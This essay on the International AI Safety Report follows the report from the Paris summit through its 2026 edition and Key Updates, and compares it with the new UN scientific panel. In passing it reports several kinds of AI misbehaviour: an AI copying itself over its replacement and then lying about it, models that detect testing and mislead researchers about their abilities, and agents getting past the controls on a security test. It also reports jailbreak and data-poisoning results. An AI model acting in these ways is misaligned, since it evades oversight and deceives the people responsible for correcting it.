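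The best-known story about the report in Paris comes from the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*. Fu thanked Bengio for the "very, very long" document, said the Chinese translation came to about 400 pages, and admitted she had not finished it. AI for Good attributed the phrase "TL:DR" to a former Chinese ambassador, presumably as a paraphrase of this joke, since the BBC did not report her using it.

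Accounts differ slightly on the panel's date. The BBC placed it before the summit, while *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), published by Tsinghua CISS, the university centre Fu works with, dates it to 10 February, the opening day. Zhao gives the same date in *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*, written for the South China Morning Post. Zhao also called the panel "closed-door", although the BBC evidently had access.

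Both Chinese versions leave out the joke. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu (2025) recalled telling the panel that the report had received much attention in China. She singled out as "particularly thought-provoking" a sentence about how the decisions of societies and governments will determine which path we take. This is a polite version written for publication, but it fits with a detail in the BBC's version, that somebody had translated the whole report into Chinese. The translation suggests real interest in the report, since it was finished within two weeks of the release, before the UK government had put even the executive summary online in other languages.

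The panel also argued about open-source AI. Fu thought it was safer because more people could find and fix its faults, and was more worried about the secrecy of the big American companies. Bengio replied that criminals could misuse open models, but conceded that it was easier to spot safety problems in DeepSeek's than in ChatGPT. The full report's section on open-weight models strikes a similar balance between these arguments. The earlier joke about the report's length made the headlines, but the report was written to support discussions like this one.

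Bengio's session may also have had an influential audience. McDermid, one of the report's senior advisers, went to the institute's meeting and dinner at a private club in Paris, where Peter Kyle and Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, spoke. McDermid could not remember being among so many current and former ministers from so many countries, but did not say how many of them had heard Bengio's session.

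### The side event of 11 February

Bengio presented the report again at an event on the evening the summit ended. Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank, organised the event with Microsoft and the association Impact AI, and a law firm hosted it. The event was by invitation only, according to Renaissance Numérique's *AI Evaluation & Learning from High-Stakes Industries & Technologies*.

Van de Blankevoort (2025) summarised the evening for the organisers in *Towards a Global Cooperation Around AI Safety*. Bengio began by stressing that the report made no recommendations and set no priorities. To illustrate loss of control, he described recent experiments in which an AI system read that a newer version would replace it, tried to copy itself over that version, and lied when asked about it. He added that companies were too focused on competition to invest enough in safety and lacked incentives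 to do so, such as liability or the threat of legal action. As at the ENS, he moved from the report's findings to his own opinions within one talk, although this time he first explained the limits of the report's scope.

The four panellists who followed him came from Microsoft, the OECD, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the non-profit Partnership on AI. They agreed that the most pressing problem was the lack of a worldwide scientific consensus on the risks of AI and how to measure and reduce them. Yet the panel came straight after a presentation of the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned to help build that consensus. In Van de Blankevoort's account, only Denise Wong of the Singapore institute connected the two, calling the report "a first step in this direction". Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, who wanted international cooperation on testing, mentioned the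 IPCC and the nuclear research centre CERN as models.

The timing left little chance of influencing the summit, because leaders had already held their plenary that day. Even an earlier slot might not have changed the statement, since journalists at the newsletter Transformer had leaked a draft beforehand and found the final version identical.

### The "back room"

Critics were angry about how the summit treated the report. Ó hÉigeartaigh complained that discussion of it was "relegated to a back room". Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* put it more strongly, saying the report was "quite literally pushed into a back room" while executives took centre stage. Wildeford wrote that the summit made the report one of many side events and then "ignored it completely". He expected France to regret this.

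None of them identified the room, which may have hosted one of the events described above or a different one. Transformer also called it a side event, so "back room" may simply mean a venue other than the Grand Palais. If so, the phrase makes the treatment sound more deliberate than it was. The main point is still accurate, because the report had no visible role in the official programme or the statement, and people who wanted to hear about it had to go elsewhere.

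The report was not alone in this. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that organisations had to hold presentations on new security threats and on companies' safety frameworks in hotels around Paris, and that the summit had "excised" discussions of risk. This is an overstatement, because McDermid spoke on a panel inside the Grand Palais about trust, AI governance and industry commitments. An OECD official chaired the panel, which also included a Japanese vice-minister and researchers from industry. The panel also seems to contradict Campos and Touzet, who wrote that the programme excluded any follow-up on the safety frameworks companies had promised in Seoul. They may have meant that the companies did not have to report on them one by one.

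Campos and Touzet also saw banners in the main hall that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

People close to the report were just as disappointed. Stuart Russell, one of its senior advisers, told Transformer that the draft declaration's failure to address catastrophic risks was "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Bengio wrote on X that the science showed major risks soon enough that leaders needed to take them much more seriously, and that the summit "missed this opportunity". Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), which quotes him, also reports that OpenAI executives said leaders in private meetings cared more about getting data centres built than about safety. The executives had an interest in saying so, but Macron's speech suggests they were right about him.

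### What can be said for the organisers

The organisers' best defence is that Paris was a different kind of meeting, with five tracks and guests from over 100 countries, so safety was bound to get a smaller share of the programme than at Bletchley. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* reported a consensus that the summit had opened more room for competing visions of AI, though some participants worried about the push towards deregulation. Rebecca Finlay, the head of Partnership on AI, told Axios that "the right conversations are happening because the right people are here". She knew the side events first-hand, having been on the panel that followed Bengio's talk on 11 February.

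More than a hundred side events took place around the summit, so being one of them was no particular slight. Anne Bouverot told deputies on 5 February that the Grand Palais couldn't hold everyone who wanted to come, according to the record of the Assemblée nationale. Despite their criticism, Campos and Touzet thought the side events showed real progress in research on managing AI risks.

Another possible reason the statement names a future panel and not an existing report is that at least 34 of the 58 signatories had never had a member on the Expert Advisory Panel. Asking Cambodia, Senegal or Uruguay to endorse a report that thirty other governments had set up might have been awkward, and a UN panel open to everyone was easier to support. The organisers do not seem to have made this argument themselves.

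These arguments justify giving the report a smaller place, but they don't explain why the statement left it out. "Trust in AI" was one of the summit's five tracks, and signatories could have noted the report without endorsing it, as ministers had done in Seoul. The report was also relevant to France's own priorities. In the statement, governments expressed concern about AI's energy use, its effect on jobs, market concentration and the gap between rich and poor countries, and the full report has a section on each. France could have cited only those sections if it wanted to avoid talk of extinction.

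Some outsiders continued to treat the report as part of the summit. Beforehand, Bello (2025), who followed the summits for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, listed the report among the results to expect in Paris. Afterwards, *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*, by the British technology trade body techUK, also included it. The host's own documents do not support counting it as a result of the summit.

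### What the contrast proves

The contrast between Seoul and Paris is poor evidence against publishing just before a summit. If short notice were the problem, Seoul should have gone worse, but ministers there mentioned the interim report by name after having it for only five days. The governments in Paris had the full report for thirteen days, and the French government had known it was coming, since Clara Chappaz co-wrote a foreword. Naming a report takes one sentence, which a drafter can write without reading the report.

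The host's priorities explain each summit's treatment of the report better than the timing does. Britain co-chaired in Seoul and was, in effect, presenting its own project to the other governments that had backed it. France had no such stake in the report. Thirteen days may well have been too few for anyone in Paris to absorb the findings, and a report published in the autumn might have shaped the negotiations on the statement, but only if the negotiators had been interested in it.

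The Seoul Declaration is good evidence that the American election of November 2024, which some critics hold responsible for the change of mood, was not the only cause. In the declaration, leaders already looked forward to an "AI Action Summit" in France, so France had dropped "safety" from the name by 21 May 2024. That was more than five months before Americans voted and only four days after the interim report came out.

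The date did matter in another way, because it determined which American administration attended. France first planned the summit for late 2024, when the delegation would have come from the Biden administration, which had signed all three Seoul texts. That delegation might have signed in Paris too, and perhaps pressed for a mention of the report. France moved the meeting to February, and Vance led the delegation instead. Bengio had no control over the date, and publishing earlier would not have helped.

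Two summits are too few to separate these causes. The Paris meeting was also much larger, and the report's situation had changed. In Seoul, ministers had reason to mention the report because they were waiting for the final version. By February 2025, Bengio had delivered the report commissioned at the Bletchley summit, and governments only had to decide what should happen next. They had not yet done so, and the UK government had offered to keep running the secretariat only until countries agreed on "a suitable long-term international home". The Paris statement would have been a natural place to announce one, and the absence of an announcement probably mattered more than the lack of praise for the report.

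### Attention and use

Fu's joke, the BBC's headline and the talks at side events all gave the reports attention, but officials use a finding only when they rely on it to set a rule, design a test or decide where to spend money. The signatories of the Statement of Intent promised such use, but with so many qualifications that it would be difficult to show that any of them had broken the promise.

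Wong and Audrey Plonk of the OECD were among the officials at the 11 February event. Wong's institute works with its counterparts in other countries on testing AI systems. Plonk described a new framework under which companies report how they manage AI risks. The OECD had contributed to the full report and planned to contribute to later editions. In Van de Blankevoort's account, however, neither official named a finding that had changed what her organisation did.

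The UN panel that the Paris signatories supported now exists. Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced the confirmation of its 40 experts, including Bengio. The panel has a similar purpose to Bengio's project, but the Paris signatories traced it to the Global Digital Compact, so it can't be counted as a result of his report.

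The ministers in Seoul created the best opportunity to use the full report in Paris. They had planned to identify thresholds, the levels at which an advanced model's risks would be severe unless mitigated, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Setting a threshold for biological weapons or cyber attacks would require knowing what current models can do, and the full report had just summarised the evidence. But the statement that governments signed in Paris did not mention thresholds.

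## Whether a different publication schedule would work better

Bengio and the British government kept to the summit timetable after Paris. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, thirteen days before the India AI Impact Summit opened. By then Bengio's writers had also begun issuing short updates between editions, and the UN General Assembly had set up a scientific panel on AI with its own calendar. The three options to compare are therefore an annual report timed to a summit, the same report with updates in between, and a standing body that does not depend on the summits.

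### The annual report in India

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has 220 pages and 1,451 references, and appeared 370 days after the full report. It covers the cyber attack disclosed in November 2025. If review and production again took 55 days, the writing would have stopped around 10 December.

Bengio and colleagues list 48 companies and civil society organisations as reviewers of this edition, up from 33, and about 70 individuals as informal reviewers. The list now included OpenAI but no longer included Zhipu, and it seems to have had no other Chinese company. The informal reviewers included Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Siméon Campos, who had both criticised the report's treatment in Paris.

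Bengio also narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The writers dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, even though the environment section had grown most in the full report. Bengio argued that rigorous analysis is especially useful where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement the work of others, including the UN panel. He did not mention the deadline, which probably mattered less this time because the planning phase was long.

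The report may also age better because it now uses new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to describe how AI might develop by 2030. It presents a slowdown, continued progress at the current rate and dramatic acceleration as plausible scenarios. These should take longer to become obsolete than a list of test scores, which a new model can make obsolete in a week.

The report's political backing may have weakened. Bengio and colleagues name 29 countries that nominated members of the Expert Advisory Panel. The United States is not one of them, although an American official had sat on the panel before. The list begins with "including", so it may be incomplete, but it would be odd to leave out the country with the most AI computing power by accident. Bengio still put the number of countries at 30 in October 2025.

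The Indian government was at least as welcoming as the French had been. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, wrote a foreword in which he tied AI safety in poorer countries to inclusion and called for fair access to computing power and data. He supported the report even though it no longer had a section on the AI divide and so suited the host's priorities less well than it would have with its old scope.

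Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records an hour-long session at the summit on 20 February in which Bengio discussed the report. He said the growing autonomy of AI agents, which can work for hours or days with less human oversight and need passwords and internet access to do so, was the change since 2025 that most deserved attention. He also called early signs of how agents interact with each other "a bit concerning".

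Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, explained why a small country should care. Singapore doesn't build aircraft, she said, but it could not run a busy airport without worrying about how others make and maintain them. She described a new Singaporean law that requires online services to take down harmful content, such as AI-generated images of women and children, once someone notifies them. She presented the law as a response to a problem Bengio had raised, not as a result of the report.

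A session with a serving minister was better than the "back room" that critics complained about in Paris. But the minister, Teo, was the only panellist from outside the project. Alondra Nelson and the moderator, Lee Tiedrich, were senior advisers to the report, and Adam Beaumont ran the institute that housed its secretariat.

### What the Key Updates added

In his foreword to the first Key Update, Bengio wrote that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace" and that significant changes could happen within months, sometimes weeks.

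The first update, published on 15 October 2025, covered new capabilities and what they meant for several risks. It described how developers had trained models to reason step by step, and reported that the best ones now answered about 26% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts in many subjects, up from less than 5% for models from early 2024. It also reported that some models could tell when they were being tested and could mislead researchers about their abilities, though the evidence came mainly from laboratories. AI had so far had little effect on overall employment and wages.

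The second update, of 25 November, covered ways to reduce the risks. According to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time. Attackers could also compromise a model by adding as few as 250 malicious documents to its training data. The number of companies with a framework for managing risk had more than doubled in 2025, but nobody knew how well they worked.

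Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the writing of the first update, with 16 other writers, most of whom also worked on the 2026 edition. The Expert Advisory Panel gave technical feedback. The acknowledgements list five other people who commented on the first update and three who commented on the second. A full edition gets far more checking, but an update covers much less material, and its mistakes can be corrected in the next edition.

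The updates were quick to write, but even they were slightly out of date when published. The first one reported that leading systems could complete over 60% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. By publication the figure had passed 70%, as PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) notes in brackets.

The same figure is also hard to compare with the full report. Bengio's note in that report had already shown o3 above 70%, so a reader who compared the two documents would conclude that AI had got worse at programming during 2025. The update used numbers from the research group Epoch AI, and differences in how people ran the test probably explain the gap. Updates can only show a trend reliably if they use the same measurements each time or explain why the measurements have changed.

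The timing of the updates was also strange. The first came 259 days after the full report, the second within six weeks of the first, and a complete new edition ten weeks after that. The updates would have been more useful in the spring and summer of 2025, when the full report was ageing and its replacement was far off. Bengio called the first update a "bridge" to the edition due before the India summit, so the summit calendar may have influenced the updates too.

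### The IPCC's pace

A body that set its own schedule could in principle take as long as it needed. The IPCC's cycle lasts five to seven years, according to Pouget and colleagues. A report commissioned at Bletchley Park would come out between late 2028 and late 2030 on that cycle.

AI moves too fast for a five-year schedule. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the new UN body, cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, systems could complete tasks 35–70% longer after three months, three to eight times as long after a year, and at least 380 times as long after five years. The five-year figure is an extrapolation and shouldn't be taken literally. But even if progress slowed a great deal, policymakers would be reading about systems that few people still used by the end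 of the five years.

The IPCC is slow partly because governments must approve its reports. When the UN designed its own panel on AI, member states chose not to require that approval.

### The UN panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025. Under the mandate described in the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel must write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, based on existing research. It must present the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum for all UN member states. It may also publish thematic briefs and update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Like the International AI Safety Report, the panel does not recommend policies. UN staff support the panel but cannot review or approve its findings.

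More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join. The secretary-general proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. On 3 March the members elected as co-chairs Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The panel had its own calendar, but its dates depended on a meeting. The members published their preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. The interim report had come out almost the same number of days before the Seoul summit. According to the United Nations transcript, Ressa said at the launch that the members had written their report in "about a month and a half", using data through May. Bengio's writers had more than twice as long for the interim report.

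The result had 36 pages of main text. That is a sensible length for busy officials, but it left only three pages for security, wider systems and the environment combined. The 2026 edition of Bengio's report has seven pages on cyber attacks alone.

Ressa also described how 40 people with different backgrounds had reached agreement. The most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, so the findings that survived were "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The members still warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They also borrowed the evidence dilemma, a central idea from Bengio's other report.

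Governments had the report when they met. The panel presented its findings at the Dialogue (IISD, 2026). The UN had convened all 193 member states for it, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The General Assembly resolution guarantees the panel this slot. A host with other priorities could still show little interest in the report, but could not easily leave it off the programme.

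In September 2026, between annual reports, the panel warned about an incident in which AI agents had got past the controls on a security test involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026) reported, the panel found weaknesses in the test's network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, and the monitoring and training of the agents. The warning came less than three months after the preliminary report, whereas readers of Bengio's full report had waited more than eight months for any update.

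### How the schedules compare

| Schedule | Speed | Review | Political backing | Dependence on a host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report before a summit | 370 days between the first two full editions | Expert Advisory Panel, senior advisers, 48 organisations | About 30 governments nominate advisers | High |
| The same, with Key Updates | Two updates in six weeks, after a gap of 259 days | Expert Advisory Panel and a few outside readers | The same | Low for updates, high for full editions |
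| UN panel | Four months from first meeting to first report, then yearly | 40 members; informal advice from others | All UN member states, through the General Assembly | Low |
| IPCC | Five to seven years | Several rounds, including governments | Governments approve the summary | Low |

The UN panel does well on speed and political backing, and it depends least on the goodwill of a summit host. Its weakness is depth, because people with other jobs can't write a review as detailed as the one from Bengio's team in a few weeks, and the panel has to cover farming, schools and children's rights as well as cyber attacks. It has written only one report so far, which its members called preliminary, and they will have longer for the next.

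Adding updates to the annual report improves it with little extra work, since the writers can reuse much of the material. But the updates don't give ministers a new reason to read it. The summit gave them one, which remains the main argument for publishing the full edition shortly before a summit.

A guaranteed audience turned out to matter more than an independent publication schedule. The UN panel, like Bengio's writers, works to a meeting's deadline, and it had less time to meet its first one. But it is required to present its findings to governments every year, which protects it from an unsympathetic host.

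### The plan for two reports

In August 2024, before the UN panel or the Key Updates existed, Pouget and colleagues proposed two reports, arguing that no single report could be fast, rigorous and politically influential at once. Governments are more likely to accept findings they have helped to shape, but involving them takes time and can weaken the text.

The UN would produce one report over several years, with governments closely involved, on a wide range of AI's risks and possibly its benefits. Independent scientists would write the other at least once a year, on advanced AI alone. Governments might endorse the questions the scientists planned to answer but would have little other influence. The scientists could then discuss uncertain subjects, such as forecasts, that governments would be tempted to politicize.

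Pouget and colleagues wanted the two groups to share advisers and hold joint events, and suggested that the UN could formally request the scientists' report as an input to its own. But they warned against linking the groups too tightly. If the scientists' fast report had to wait for the UN, it could come out late, and if the two groups had to agree, the scientists might soften their findings.

About half of this plan has happened. Bengio's report is still annual and led by scientists, and in 2026 it became narrower and added forecasts, much as the proposal had recommended. Two of its senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, also sit on the UN panel. But the UN panel produces another fast report, written by independent scientists and other experts without government approval, instead of the slow one in the plan.

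Pouget and colleagues had considered something similar and advised against it. They described a UN committee on the effects of radiation, where governments supply data and comment on drafts but do not approve the reports. They thought this worked because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee has only 31 member countries. They believed a purely scientific UN process on AI could dilute the content on risks and still fail to win over governments.

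At the UN launch, Bengio took the opposite view, arguing that evidence and preferences are different things and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". He gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example, and said people who had seen it advised the UN to keep evidence and preferences apart. Under the UN's arrangement, scientists describe the evidence and governments then argue about policy at the Global Dialogue.

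An AFP reporter at the launch doubted that this would be enough. The IPCC had also spent decades explaining the science, she said, and "it didn't work". But governments had approved the IPCC's summaries, so if they still didn't act, a share in the drafting doesn't guarantee action either. Pouget and colleagues could answer that governments would still find a text they had approved harder to ignore than France found the full report in Paris.

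The drawback of the UN's choice is that the two reports are now more alike than Pouget and colleagues intended. They wanted one report for depth and the other for political agreement, and nobody is producing the second kind. Bengio chairs one of the two current reports and co-chairs the other, which should help keep them from duplicating work but gives a government that distrusts him a reason to doubt both.

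### The third edition and its home

In India, Bengio said he was "committed to continue supporting such reporting". Neither he nor the British government seems to have announced a date for a third edition or said whether it will again precede a summit.

The next summit makes that decision harder. It will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The announcement does not mention Bengio's report. Summits came about a year apart in 2025 and 2026, so Bengio could publish annually and just before each one, but he cannot do both in 2027. A third edition in February would come more than four months before the summit, and one in June would come 16 months after the second edition.

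The timetable of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI complicates things further. Its next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. If Bengio waited until June, he would be presenting two reports to many of the same governments within a few weeks.

Publishing in February and adding a Key Update in early June would probably work best. Ministers' staff would have four months to use the full text in preparing for the summit, and the update could cover the newest models. However, fewer journalists might write about a February edition with no summit to connect it to, and the writers might find it easier to miss their deadline.

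The report also still lacks a permanent home. In 2024, Pouget and colleagues assessed three candidates and found none ideal:

- **The network of AI safety institutes** was the natural successor to the British secretariat and unlikely to fall apart over politics, but it was small, new and made up mostly of rich countries. It was unclear whether China could join.
- **The OECD** had long experience of producing yearly expert reports. Its members are mostly wealthy and aligned with the West, however, and it usually needs all of them to agree.
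- **The International Science Council**, which brings together scientific bodies from around the world, was the most independent and inclusive of the three. It often raises money project by project, and companies might not take it as seriously as a government body.

They also expected that the British might have to carry on until someone else was ready, and this has happened. For the 2026 edition, nine people at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila ran the secretariat, and the British state again owned the copyright. The UK government has since withdrawn its own page for the full report and sends readers to a separate website, where it says future editions will appear. This makes the report look less British, but an institution still has to employ the secretariat.

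If Britain stopped paying, the UN panel would be the obvious place to move the work. Pouget and colleagues thought a UN-led scientific report would be the most viable option if only one report could continue. They advised against giving the UN both reports, because it would struggle to match the British institute's technical expertise and might compromise the scientists' independence. The panel's three pages on security and the environment suggest that they were right to worry about depth.
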